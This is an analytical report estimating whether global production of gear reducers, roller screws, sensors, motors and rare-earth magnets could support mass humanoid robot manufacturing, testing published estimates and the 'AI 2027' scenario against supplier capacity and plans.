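Pressing gears instead of cutting them could matter more than any of the announced factories, since one press might replace dozens of cutting lines. But a saving of only about a quarter suggests that most of the cost is in steps that pressing doesn't remove, probably including the bearings, assembly and testing. Schaeffler's reported plans also don't include a production volume. Pressed gears will have to survive billions of bends in real robots, and a 10,000-hour test takes about 14 months unless the maker speeds it up with heavier loads.

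### How many reducers does the world make?

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes, 2 million cycloidal reducers and 12 million strain wave gears a year. The component ceiling is 500,000 humanoids for both planetary gearboxes and cycloidal reducers, and one million for strain wave gears.

The figure of 12 million strain wave gears, which would make them the most plentiful of the three, is hard to reconcile with what the makers report. Market Publishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)* puts world production in 2024 at about 2.0 million, and the market note *Harmonic Drive, JP3608600008* (2026) puts it at 2.41 million.

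The makers' own sales point to a similar total for 2025:

- Leaderdrive sold 425,000 strain wave gears, 72.5 percent more than in 2024, according to 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026).
- Laifual sold 292,000.
- Two makers in Shenzhen sold 305,000 to robot makers in China, and smaller suppliers sold roughly 330,000 more, by the prospectus's count.
- Harmonic Drive Systems had revenue of about 2.5 billion yuan, according to a filing by Leaderdrive under its Chinese name, 绿的谐波 (2026). At 1,900 yuan per gear, that would be 1.3 million gears.

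The sum is about 2.7 million. The least certain figure is the 1.3 million for Harmonic Drive. It is too high because the company also sells other products, but the company's average price outside China may be lower than 1,900 yuan, which would make the figure too low. The list also leaves out some smaller makers outside China. Even so, total output would have to more than quadruple to reach 12 million.

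Factory capacity doesn't close the gap either. Together, Harmonic Drive, Leaderdrive and Laifual could make about 4.9 million gears a year. A broker's report cited in 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) puts Harmonic Drive's 2026 capacity at 3.47 million. That is plausible, because Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) announced an expansion of one factory to 220,000 a month, or 2.6 million a year. Leaderdrive could make 640,000 in 2025 and used 68 percent of that capacity, according to 中财网's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026). Laifual could make 64,800 a month in July 2026, or about 780,000 a year, according to its interim results (2026).

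Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, valuing China's strain wave gear market at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025. But Harmonic Drive's total worldwide revenue and the gear sales of Leaderdrive and Laifual add up to only about 3.2 billion yuan, so this estimate also looks too high.

The 12 million might include cheap, imprecise gears or output from factories that were planned but not built, neither of which would help a robot maker now. At 12 gears per robot, 2.7 million gears a year would be enough for about 225,000 humanoids, and 4.9 million for about 410,000. At either level of output, strain wave gears would be the scarcest of the three types instead of the most plentiful.

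The number of gearboxes each robot needs is also uncertain. The prospectus gives a figure of about 20, but its market data imply only about 10 for the humanoids that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, many of which were small. At 20 per robot, current output would be enough for only 135,000 robots.

For now, robot makers are not close to these limits. The prospectus forecasts that humanoids in China will use about 600,000 strain wave gears in 2026, less than a quarter of last year's world output. *Humanoid Robotics*, by calypsoresearch, estimates that robot makers would use only 40 percent of existing capacity even in its most optimistic near-term case.

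### The makers' plans and the three test rates

The table below shows how many reducers each test rate needs and what multiple of present output that is. The strain wave column gives two multiples, one based on the 12 million estimate and one on 2.7 million.

| Robots a year | Planetary | Cycloidal | Strain wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 million (2×) | 4 million (2×) | 12 million (1× or 4.4×) |
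| 12 million | 72 million (24×) | 48 million (24×) | 144 million (12× or 53×) |
| 1 billion | 6 billion (2,000×) | 4 billion (2,000×) | 12 billion (1,000× or 4,400×) |

Like the ceilings, these multiples leave no reducers for other industries.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with existing expansion plans. They think this would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If a demand shock hit at the end of 2027, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They point out that these parts need micrometre precision, compared with nanometre precision for computer chips, and that gear factories don't need clean rooms.

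The plans that strain wave makers have announced are more modest:

| Maker | Capacity a year | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems | 3.47 million (2026) | The broker calls its expansion conservative |
| Leaderdrive | 640,000 (2025) | 1 million more by the end of 2028 |
| Laifual | 475,000 (end of 2025) | 960,000 by the end of 2026, then a new factory for 800,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Schaeffler | | Volume production of pressed gears from 2027 |

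If Laifual's new factory adds to its existing capacity, the two Chinese companies will roughly triple their combined capacity, from 1.1 million to 3.4 million gears a year. Without growth at Harmonic Drive, the three companies' total would rise by only half, to about 6.9 million. A doubling of output by 2028 is still believable, and output could rise further, because the makers aren't using all of their present capacity. The prospectus also forecasts that robot makers in China will need 6.4 million strain wave gears in 2028 and 20.7 million in 2030, far more than the announced factories could supply.

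Leaderdrive, the largest Chinese maker, planned to finish its million-gear expansion by the end of 2026 but has postponed it by two years, as 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B* (2026) reported. This is partly because robot designs keep changing, so Leaderdrive prefers lines that can switch quickly between models. Its customers are also starting to design their own reducers, including Unitree, which by some reports bought about 70 percent of its upper-limb strain wave gears from Leaderdrive in 2025. Rivals are cutting costs too, and Laifual's cost per gear fell by 27 percent in a year, to 351 yuan. A third of Leaderdrive's existing capacity was idle in 2025, so it had little need to expand quickly.

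A large and lasting jump in demand would remove most of these reasons. There are already signs of stronger demand. Laifual had unfilled orders for more than 400,000 gears at the end of July 2026, about six months of production. Harmonic Drive's order backlog rose 42 percent in the year to March 2026, partly because AI robots were entering mass production, according to Envalith. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Apex Dynamics named planetary gearboxes as a main source of growth.

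It is much harder to see how the industry could reach 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. From experience, Laifual expects a gear factory to take about a year to build. It orders machines during construction and expects to have them installed about a month after the building is finished. Training workers takes one to three months. A company that started building in January 2028 would probably get its first gears in early 2029, after the date in *AI 2027*. (Final assembly plants have their own construction times.)

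In 2028, makers could run existing lines harder and add machines to their existing buildings. Laifual did this in the first seven months of 2026, in a factory opened in August 2025, and raised its monthly capacity by 64 percent. At that pace, capacity doubles about every ten months, and a 24-fold increase takes nearly four years. The industry as a whole has grown more slowly. China's output of robot reducers rose 63.9 percent in 2025, according to official statistics cited by Leaderdrive (绿的谐波), and at that rate a 24-fold increase would take more than six years.

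Machine tools would be an even bigger problem. Making 144 million strain wave gears a year would take 180 factories like the one Laifual plans, with about 19,600 production lines in total. The factories would need only 36,000 production workers, at around 200 each, so labour is unlikely to be the limit. But machine-tool makers would have to expand before they could equip so many lines. Laifual can have its machines within a month of finishing a building partly because few others are ordering them. Leaderdrive says buyers already wait 12 to 24 months for foreign thread grinders, which are used to make roller screws.

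The 10- to 30-fold estimate for the end of 2030 is therefore optimistic but not absurd, particularly if pressing replaces much of the cutting. However, that estimate is for three years after the shock, while *AI 2027* allows only one year. Making one million robots a year would be far easier. It would require doubling the output of planetary and cycloidal gearboxes, and designers could probably use fewer strain wave gears than the example robot has.

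### Swapping one reducer for another

The cycloidal ceiling of 500,000 robots is a limit on the example design, which robot makers don't have to follow. The humanoids in Laifual's prospectus have about 20 strain wave gears, and a designer can leave out cycloidal reducers. The prospectus forecasts that China's robot industry will spend ten times as much on planetary gearboxes in 2030 as in 2025, but only about twice as much on RV reducers.

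Swapping one type of reducer for another doesn't increase the total supply, though. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the world makes 17 million reducers of all three types. If any of them could go in any joint, that would be enough for about 770,000 robots with 22 reducers each. With 2.7 million strain wave gears instead of 12 million, the total falls to 7.7 million, enough for only 350,000 robots. In practice, the reducers aren't all interchangeable, because the RV reducers in the table start at 100 Nm and are far too big for a wrist.

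Swapping gearbox types mainly helps by letting designers choose the type that is easiest to make in larger numbers, probably the planetary gearbox. It has no thin flexing wall or flexible bearing, and most automatic car transmissions already contain several planetary gear sets. Car-gear plants would need to adapt to smaller sizes and finer tolerances, but they already have gear-cutting machines and people who know how to run them.

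Replacing a strain wave gear with an ordinary planetary gearbox reduces precision. At the shoulder, the change raises the play at the end of a 60 cm arm from under 0.1 mm to as much as 1.7 mm. An encoder on the output side can measure the error, but the limb can still move freely within the gap between the teeth. This matters a lot when pushing a connector into a socket, though hardly at all when carrying boxes. Makers can reduce backlash by grinding the gears more finely and matching them in pairs, but this slows production and so removes much of the reason for switching. High gear ratios also need extra stages, which make the gearbox longer and heavier.

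A reasonable compromise would be to use planetary gearboxes in the legs and waist and strain wave gears only in the arms. Each robot would then need only six strain wave gears, so current output would be enough for 450,000 robots instead of 225,000. But each robot would also need about 12 planetary gearboxes, and by Denain and Rivière's figures, the world makes enough of those for only 250,000 robots.

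### Stronger motors with less gearing

A designer can also use quasi-direct drive, in which the motor is strong enough to need only a single planetary stage with a low ratio, usually between 6:1 and 10:1. The gears are simple, and the joint absorbs shocks well because an outside push can turn it easily. *2026人形机器人产业展望* (任, 郑 and 周, 2026) reports that AgiBot's Q1, a humanoid small enough to fit in a backpack, has quasi-direct-drive joints about the size of an egg.

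The Q1 is small because the torque a robot's joints need rises steeply with its size. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, it weighs eight times as much and its limbs are twice as long, so its joints need 16 times the torque. A motor that doubles in every dimension gives only eight times the torque, so full-size robots need more gearing or disproportionately large motors.

Ignoring friction, a knee joint that has to produce 75 Nm of torque needs 0.75 Nm from its motor with a gear ratio of 100, and 7.5 Nm with a ratio of 10. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and its heat rises with the square of the current, so the same motor would give off about 100 times as much heat at the lower ratio and soon burn out. The designer has to use a bigger motor.

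Torque grows with the square of the rotor's radius, so a rotor of the same length has to be about 3.2 times as wide to produce ten times the torque. Its surface area and the coils around it also grow 3.2 times. At the same current density, the coils give off about 3.2 times as much heat whenever the robot stands with bent knees or holds a load. The battery has to supply that energy, and the leg has to dissipate it as heat.

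humanoid.guide (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between torque density, efficiency, cost and how easily an outside force can move the joint. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that weight would not suffer much. But a magnet layer of the same thickness on the wider rotor contains about 3.2 times as much NdFeB.

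## Can linear actuators, motors, sensors and hands be made fast enough?

Robot makers can also use fewer gearboxes by driving some joints with screws, as Tesla does in the knees and elbows of Optimus. The strongest kind, the planetary roller screw, is at least as hard to make as a strain wave gear. Every joint needs a motor and sensors, whatever mechanism it uses.

### How a planetary roller screw works

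When a screw turns once, its nut moves along the shaft by a fixed distance called the lead. If the lead is 5 mm and the screw pushes 5 cm from the knee's axis, it does the work of a reducer with a ratio of

$$N = \frac{2\pi r}{\text{lead}} = \frac{2\pi \times 50\text{ mm}}{5\text{ mm}} \approx 63$$

where $r$ is the distance from the screw to the joint's axis. Ignoring friction, the motor has to supply only about 4 Nm for the knee to produce 250 Nm. (The ratio changes somewhat as the knee bends, because the screw then pushes at a different angle.)

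In the simplest type, the lead screw, the nut's thread slides against the shaft's thread, and friction wastes much of the motor's power. A ball screw reduces this friction with steel balls that roll between the two threads. However, each ball touches the thread over a tiny area, and the balls have to fit within one turn of the thread. With a lead of 5 mm, they can be only about 3 mm across.

A planetary roller screw replaces the balls of a ball screw with threaded rollers, which circle the shaft like the planets in a planetary gearbox. Every ridge on every roller presses against both the shaft and the nut. The ridges can be close together because the shaft carries several threads side by side. Five threads spaced 1 mm apart give a lead (travel per turn) of 5 mm. On a shaft 12 mm thick, nine rollers 30 mm long would touch the shaft at about 270 points, whereas a ball screw of the same size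 would have about 50 balls. Spreading the load over so many contacts lets the screw carry more weight and survive jolts that would dent the track of a ball screw.

The contacts share the load only if the threads match closely. A roller that is a few micrometres too thick carries more than its share and wears out early. A screw with nine rollers has 11 threaded parts, including the shaft and nut, and the maker has to hold tight tolerances on all of them.

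### Why the threads take so long to grind

Humanoid designers are most interested in the inverted roller screw. Its rollers stay with the shaft and travel along the inside of a long nut. The motor's magnets can sit directly on the outside of the nut, which makes the actuator compact. But the long thread is on the inside of a narrow tube. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining*, a review of ways to cut these threads, identifies this as the main difficulty. The shape of the nut lowers quality and output, and has kept the inverted screw from being used more widely.

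EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* sets out the steps for such a nut. The maker starts with a forged or sawn blank, turns both ends on a lathe and roughs out the bore. Heat treatment then hardens the steel to 60 on the Rockwell C scale, about as hard as a good knife. The heat also distorts the part slightly, so the precise work has to come afterwards, when the steel is hardest to cut. A second machine turns and grinds the outside, and another finishes the bore before the thread gets its final shape. The shaft needs its own sequence, and EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* includes a step for drilling a deep hole through the centre.

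To grind the internal thread, the machine must reach into the bore with a small wheel on a long, thin spindle. If the wheel presses hard, the spindle bends and the thread loses its shape, so the machine takes many light passes. Heat from grinding can also soften the hardened surface. The small wheel wears quickly, so the machine must often stop to reshape it.

EMAG and the Junker Group are among the companies that sell suitable grinders, and Junker's can grind the thread directly into an unthreaded blank. Leaderdrive reports a wait of 12 to 24 months for foreign thread grinders. With that wait, a screw maker that ordered machines in January 2028 would receive them between January 2029 and January 2030. A large jump in demand would lengthen the wait.

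The review also covers three faster methods. Makers can turn the thread on a lathe, cut it with a spinning ring of teeth (whirling), or press it into the steel between hard dies (rolling). Rolling takes seconds and suits the rollers and shaft, which have their threads on the outside, but it is much harder to do inside a nut. Rolling could therefore speed up production of ten of the 11 threaded parts, while the nut would still be slow to make.

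### Which robots use roller screws?

The only published count of joints using roller screws in a particular robot comes from KGG, a screw vendor. Its *miniature planetary roller screw focus on humanoid robot actuators* (2024) states that 8 to 10 of the 14 linear joints in Tesla's robot will use them. Morgan Stanley analysts expect roller screws to eventually make up most of the screws in humanoids, according to Holistic News' *The Great Game for a Small Screw*.

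Other designs use rotary actuators instead of linear ones in many or all of their main joints. The legs of X2-N use rotary actuators with planetary gears, as do the egg-sized joints of AgiBot's Q1. Atlas, made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, has joints that can turn continuously, according to investor slides from Hyundai Motor Group (2026). A screw pushing on a lever can't turn a joint all the way round, so at least those joints must use rotary actuators.

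This makes roller screws easier to avoid than gearboxes. A screw shortage would force Tesla to redesign its robot's legs, but other companies could keep building. The rotary joints used instead of screws each need a reducer, though, and reducers are even scarcer than screws.

Few companies make roller screws. KGG's *the application of planetary roller screws in humanoid robots and market development* (2025) names GSA and Rollvis of Switzerland and Ewellix of Sweden among the leading makers. GSA bought Rollvis in 2016, and Schaeffler bought Ewellix in 2022. These makers and a few others have more than 70 percent of the market, and China imports about 80 percent of the roller screws it uses. Some Chinese companies have started mass production, but many more were still running trials in mid-2025. McKinsey contrasts roller screws with ball screws, which machine tools and factory automation already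 use in large numbers.

### The ceilings for screws, sensors and motors

Denain and Rivière estimate higher ceilings for all of these parts than for planetary and cycloidal gearboxes. The table compares them with the three test rates. A multiple of 8 means that robots alone would need eight times the world's present output.

| Component | Ceiling (humanoids a year) | At 1 million a year | At 12 million | At 1 billion |
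|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 0.8× | 9.6× | 800× |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 0.8× | 9.6× | 800× |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 0.7× | 8× | 670× |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 0.4× | 4.8× | 400× |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 0.2× | 2.6× | 220× |

Building a million robots a year would require less than the world's current output of each component. But it would use 80 percent of the torque sensors and encoders, which now go to other users, so in practice suppliers would have to expand. Building twelve million a year would require roughly a tenfold increase in production of both kinds of sensor, less than half the increase needed for planetary gearboxes.

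Denain and Rivière warn that their output figures are probably too low, which seems right for motors and encoders. But the roller-screw figure may be too high for a robot like Optimus. At eight to ten screws each, 1.5 million robots a year would need 12 to 15 million screws, a large number for a part that KGG, which sells it, described in December 2024 as used only in aviation and other high-end applications. If the estimate assumes a robot with fewer screws, the number of Optimus robots that could be built is proportionally lower.

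### Why motors are the easy part

If the example robot has one motor for each of its 22 reducers, the ceiling for servo motors, which can hold a commanded position, corresponds to about 100 million motors a year. The world makes far more motors than that in total. Electric cars, factory machines, washing machines and power tools all use brushless motors, which have the same basic parts as a robot's: a stack of thin steel sheets, copper coils and a rotor with permanent magnets.

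The production steps are also the same. Presses stamp the steel sheets, automatic machines wind the coils, and other machines fix the magnets in place. A motor factory needs new tooling to make motors of a different size, but it can keep most of its process and staff. One new plant in Slovakia can make up to 280,000 electric-car drive systems a year, according to its owner, the Korean car-parts maker Hyundai Mobis (2026).

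Schaeffler is making the same bet. Carstens (2026) writes in *Production reimagined*, an article for the company's magazine, that a humanoid has about 30 actuators, many of which can be derived from car parts. Schaeffler plans to use its automated coil winding for the actuators and to form bearing rings 1 mm thick without machining.

A motor plant can add shifts or winding machines within months, but it can't make the NdFeB magnets that go inside the motors. A magnet shortage would stop motor production no matter how many plants there were.

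### Encoders

An encoder has to measure a joint's angle very finely. If it divides a full turn into 4,096 steps, the robot can place the end of a 60 cm arm only to within about 0.9 mm. With 131,072 steps, that falls to 0.03 mm. Optical encoders measure the angle by reading a patterned disc, while magnetic encoders use a chip to read a magnetised ring.

A cheaper encoder can measure small joint movements if it is on the motor's side of the gearbox. With a gear ratio of 100, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, so 4,096 steps per motor turn become about 410,000 per joint turn. But this encoder can't detect backlash or bending in the gears, so many designers add a second one on the output, which doubles the number of encoders per joint.

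Even so, encoders should be easier to scale up than gears, since magnetic ones consist mostly of chips. Chip makers already produce 31 billion MEMS sensors a year, by Denain and Rivière's count. These are tiny mechanical sensors etched into silicon, such as the motion sensors in phones. McKinsey rates encoders as medium-risk. They are widely available, but many respond too slowly or handle faults too poorly for a robot that balances on two legs. Qualifying encoders for humanoids is likely to take longer than adding capacity to make them.

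### Why force sensors are slow to calibrate

A joint's torque sensor measures torque around one axis, while a six-axis force sensor, usually in the wrist or ankle, measures force along three axes and torque around each of them. The robot can use a wrist sensor to detect whether a plug is jammed or sliding into its socket, and an ankle sensor to find where its weight rests on its foot.

Inside is a metal part with thin beams, and on the beams are strain gauges, whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. The difficulty is that a push in any direction bends several beams at once. To separate the six loads, the sensor's electronics multiply the gauge readings by a table of numbers:

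$$\mathbf{F} = C\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of readings from six gauge circuits, $\mathbf{F}$ is the list of six forces and torques, and $C$ is a table with 36 entries. The entries differ between sensors because no two sensors have exactly the same beams or gauge positions. The maker has to find the entries for each sensor by applying a series of known loads and recording the readings, often at several temperatures.

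McKinsey names ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot among the few suppliers of six-axis sensors for robots, and reports that they automate little of their production. More machine tools would not raise output much unless the makers also added precise calibration equipment. The car industry offers little help either, since cars don't need six-axis sensors.

Still, calibration looks like a problem that money could solve fairly quickly. If a rig took half an hour per sensor and ran around the clock for 300 days a year, it would calibrate 14,400 sensors a year. With one sensor in each wrist and ankle, 12 million robots would need 48 million sensors, and calibrating them in a year would take about 3,300 rigs. A rig mostly needs to apply accurate loads and log data, so a general machine builder could probably copy one more easily than a thread grinder.

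Designers can also leave some sensors out. X2-N estimates joint torque from motor current, and a robot that only carries boxes may not need a force sensor in each wrist. So although torque sensors have one of the lowest ceilings in the table, they are unlikely to hold up production for long.

### Dexterous hands could triple the number of parts

A pair of hands like Optimus's has about 50 actuators, so adding them to a robot with 22 body actuators brings the total to about 72, or 3.3 times as many. Denain and Rivière's warning that dexterous hands could triple demand for reducers therefore holds even with the correct count of 50 for both hands.

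The same increase applies to motors. If hand motors also came from the 100 million servo motors made each year, that supply would be enough for only 1.4 million robots instead of 4.5 million. At 12 million robots a year, hands alone would need 600 million small actuators.

Finger parts come from different production lines than hip parts. Denain and Rivière point out that existing makers of strain wave gears may not have enough capacity to produce them in such small sizes. Small motors with small gearboxes, however, are common in car mirrors, door locks, cameras and toys. Many have moulded plastic or pressed-metal gears, which are cheap to make by the million but are less precise and wear faster, especially in a hand that lifts tools all day. Tesla's trouble with fragile hands suggests that making hands durable is currently harder than making enough of them.

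Touch sensors are also hard to make in large numbers. McKinsey finds that many of the leading designs come from start-ups and research companies, and that there is no standard a large supplier could build a factory around.

Robots may not need dexterous hands at first. Denain and Rivière argue that warehouse work, logistics and light manufacturing, the most likely early uses, don't require full dexterity. They add that better software often makes up for simple hardware, citing Physical Intelligence, a robot-software company whose robots do high-precision tasks with plain grippers. A gripper can work with a single motor, so a pair of grippers might add two actuators to the robot, compared with 50 for a pair of dexterous hands.

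Early buyers' plans support this. Hyundai wants Atlas to sort car parts into order from 2028 and to start assembly only in 2030. In Germany, Schaeffler will first use robots to move boxes, and their supplier, Humanoid (2026), leaves dexterous work such as assembly and packaging for later.

The argument is weaker for the robots in *AI 2027*, which build factories and more robots within months, because wiring a machine or fitting a connector in a tight space is hard with two grippers. Still, not every robot on a site needs hands with fingers. If one in five had Optimus-style hands and the rest had grippers, the average robot would need about 12 extra actuators instead of 50, and total actuator demand would rise by roughly half.

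### What the big suppliers have promised

Hyundai Mobis has the most specific plan among large suppliers outside China. It agreed at the CES trade show in January 2026 to supply actuators for Atlas. In October, 이 (2026) reported in *아틀라스 관절 현대모비스, 심장은 삼성SDI·LG엔솔* that Mobis had won the whole order. Hyundai Motor Group's slides show an American plant opening in 2028 that would make more than 350,000 actuators a year. A plant with an initial capacity of 30,000 robots a year is due to open the same year, a date Hyundai Motor (2026) repeated in August.

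Those two capacities don't match. The broker LS Securities estimates that each Atlas has 31 body actuators, according to Financial News' *30,000 Atlas Units Would Mean 1.4 Trillion Won* (2026). At that count, the robot plant would need 930,000 actuators a year at full output, and 350,000 would be enough for only about 11,300 robots. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* gives about ten actuators per Atlas, which would make the capacities match. But ten is too few for a machine with two jointed arms and two jointed legs, and the figure may come from dividing one capacity by the other.

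The gap may not matter in 2028, because the robot plant probably won't be running at full capacity by then. In April 2026, Hyundai's chairman, Euisun Chung, gave 2030 as the date for making up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung*. Mobis could also enlarge the actuator plant or ship actuators from Korea.

Mobis planned to start making prototype actuators at its Uiwang research centre in November 2026, according to *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다* (함, 2026), a report on the company's earnings call. It expects to begin supplying them in 2028, after testing their performance and reliability with its customer. Mobis already mass-produces car steering systems, which its president describes as technologically similar to actuators (*Hyundai Mobis President KyuSeok Lee*, Asia Business Daily), yet it is allowing about two years from agreement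 to delivery. Testing and design take up much of that time, and a bigger budget would shorten them only in part.

LS Securities assumes a price of $800 to $1,100 per actuator, or $25,000 to $34,000 per robot. Asia Business Daily reports that Hyundai's long-term target is to build a whole Atlas for $30,000 once it has made more than 50,000. If actuators still made up 60 percent of that cost, each would have to cost about $580.

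Schaeffler has signed more customers. In May 2026, Humanoid announced a five-year agreement under which Schaeffler will supply more than half of the joint actuators for its wheeled robots through 2031. Humanoid expects to need a seven-digit number of actuators from Schaeffler, which means at least a million, or an average of 200,000 a year. *Schaeffler Eyes 1,000+ Humanoid Robots Across Global Factories by 2032* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays an estimate that the deal could equip up to 100,000 robots. The two figures are consistent if each robot uses about ten actuators from Schaeffler and the rest from other suppliers. However, reaching a million actuators depends on Humanoid selling tens of thousands of robots, and Schaeffler itself has agreed to take only a number in the low thousands.

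Schaeffler planned to begin mass production of robot components before the end of 2026, according to Carstens. *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training* (Monika, 2026) reported that on October 20 the company opened a 7,500-square-metre factory in Taicang, China, where six humanoids help assemble joint modules. Schaeffler's chief executive, Klaus Rosenfeld, told Reuters in May that it had five humanoid contracts and expected orders worth hundreds of millions of euros by 2030, according to Orusov. At €500 per actuator, even €900 million would buy only 1.8 million actuators, enough for 60,000 robots. Rosenfeld also assumes in his forecast that the world will make at least a million humanoids by the end of the decade.

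Both suppliers are creating some of the demand themselves. Hyundai plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots in its own car plants. Schaeffler will use at least a thousand robots from Hexagon Robotics, another of its actuator customers, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). It will also use a mid-four-digit number from Neura Robotics, according to Schaeffler's *An alliance for the future*. This avoids suppliers waiting for orders while buyers wait for lower prices, but only for as many robots as the suppliers' own factories can use.

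The Mobis plant and the Humanoid contract together come to about 550,000 actuators a year, enough for some 18,000 robots with 30 actuators each. A million such robots a year would need 30 million. Chinese companies account for most of today's production, and the 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids of 2026 probably contain more than a million actuators. Even if the Western and Korean plans both succeed in full, they will add fewer actuators a year than that.

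## Does the world make enough rare-earth magnets?

Each of these actuators also needs permanent magnets, but Denain and Rivière don't list magnets in their published tables. They count servo motors as finished parts, so their ceiling for motors doesn't show how many more motors the world's magnet supply could support.

The world makes roughly 300,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets a year, enough for about 100 million humanoids at 3 kg each. These figures are uncertain, and many of the magnets also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, which are far scarcer than neodymium.

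### What the magnet does

A permanent magnet supplies the field in the narrow air gap around a motor's rotor without using any power. The energy product, measured in kilojoules per cubic metre, indicates how much field a given volume of magnet can maintain. The smallest volume that will do the job is

$$V_m = \frac{B_g^2\,V_g}{\mu_0\,(BH)_{max}}$$

where $B_g$ is the field in the gap, $V_g$ is the volume of the gap, $(BH)_{max}$ is the energy product and $\mu_0$ is a physical constant.

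The motor in the first section has a rotor 3 cm in radius and 2 cm long. If its gap is 1 mm, filling the gap with a strong field of 0.8 tesla takes at least 36 grams of NdFeB with an energy product of 400 kJ/m³. That energy product is near the top of the range of 199 to 414 in S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026). Ferrite, the cheap ceramic in fridge magnets, has an energy product of about 30, so the same field would take more than 60 cubic centimetres of it, which is more than the volume of the whole rotor. A designer who uses ferrite has to accept a weaker field and build a bigger motor.

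Coercivity is a magnet's resistance to losing its magnetism in an opposing field. A motor's coils produce such a field, which is strongest when the joint pushes hardest. NdFeB loses roughly half its coercivity when heated from room temperature to 120 °C. A robot that crouches with a heavy box sends a large current through knee motors that are barely turning, so their magnets get hot while they are exposed to a strong opposing field. If the magnetization in part of a magnet reverses, cooling doesn't restore it, and the joint stays weaker.

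Designers can guard against this with a thicker magnet or one that contains dysprosium or terbium. These heavy rare earths replace some of the magnet's neodymium and make the direction of its magnetism harder to change. They also weaken the magnet slightly, because their magnetism points against that of the iron.

Magnet makers grade their magnets by heat resistance, from N (lowest) through M, H, SH, UH and EH to AH (highest). H magnets work up to about 120 °C and SH magnets up to about 150 °C, according to *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, Alden's article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

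### From ore to finished magnet

Making these magnets takes many steps, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) describes in *Rare Earth Elements*. Miners first crush the ore and separate the rare-earth minerals from waste rock, using flotation, density or magnetism. A chemical plant then dissolves the concentrated minerals and turns them into a mixture of rare-earth compounds. Much of the dysprosium and terbium comes instead from clays in southern China and Myanmar that hold the metals loosely enough for miners to wash them out with chemicals.

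Refiners then separate the elements, which is hard because they are chemically so alike. They mix the dissolved material with a solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, and repeat this many times. A separation line can have more than 1,000 linked tanks and take days or weeks to settle at the required purity, according to the investment blog crosscurrents28. The line produces oxides, including NdPr oxide, a blend of neodymium and praseodymium.

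An electric current passed through molten salt turns the oxide into metal. The magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin flakes and mills them into a fine powder. A press compacts the powder inside a magnetic field, which lines up the grains, and a furnace sinters it, fusing the grains without fully melting them. The maker then cuts the resulting brittle block to shape, coats it against rust and magnetises it. New factories lose a lot of material at this stage. According to crosscurrents28, only 70 to 80 percent of their magnets pass at first, compared with 90 percent in mature Chinese plants.

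Most mined rare earths do not end up in magnets. Mines produced 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2025, according to Mining Technology. S&P Global puts the world's use of NdPr oxide that year at 108,000 tonnes and estimates that recycling supplied 34 percent of it. Mines therefore supplied about 71,000 tonnes, or 18 percent of their total output. The rest of that output is largely cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little. A mine that expands to sell more NdPr also has to find a use for more than four times as much of the other rare earths.

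A robot with 3 kg of magnets contains about 0.85 kg of neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) metal. Making that metal takes about 1 kg of NdPr oxide, which requires a mine to produce around 5.5 kg of mixed oxides, not counting losses.

### How much magnet is in a humanoid?

Published estimates mostly fall between 2 and 4.5 kg of magnets per robot, the range that Alden gives. The commodity-news agency Argus has published estimates of 2 to 4 kg, in *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*, and 3.5 to 4 kg, in *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025). The research firm Adamas Intelligence estimates over 30 tonnes for every 10,000 robots, or over 3 kg each, in *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readiesd, Germany’s NEURA raises $1.4B*.

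*Managing supply risks for critical materials in drones and robotics*, a 2026 commentary in *Chem Circularity*, puts the mass of rare-earth magnets in Optimus at up to 3.5 kg. Nandi (2026) summarises the commentary in *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing*, on the news site AZoRobotics.

None of these figures clearly comes from taking a robot apart and weighing it. Argus attributes its higher range to industry estimates, and Nandi writes that Optimus "reportedly" contains 3.5 kg. Alden gives 4.5 kg as the top of a published range but doesn't tie it to a particular robot.

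A rough calculation from motor sizes gives a lower number, about 1.7 kg of magnets per robot. A 3 mm layer of magnets around the example rotor weighs about 85 grams, more than twice the 36-gram minimum, which leaves a margin against demagnetisation. The total assumes 12 motors of that size in the legs, waist and shoulders, 16 smaller motors with 30 grams of magnets each, and 50 finger motors with 3 grams each.

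The example motor needs a gear ratio of 33 to produce 75 Nm at the knee. With a ratio of 10, as in quasi-direct drive, the rotor and its ring of magnets would have to be about 1.8 times as wide. Making this change to all 12 large motors raises the total magnet mass to about 2.5 kg.

Alden also attributes the spread to gearing. Western humanoids tend to use high-ratio strain wave gears and small motors, which puts them at the low end, while many Chinese designs use quasi-direct drive and are at the high end. It makes sense for a Chinese company with cheap magnets to use more of them and spend less on precision gears.

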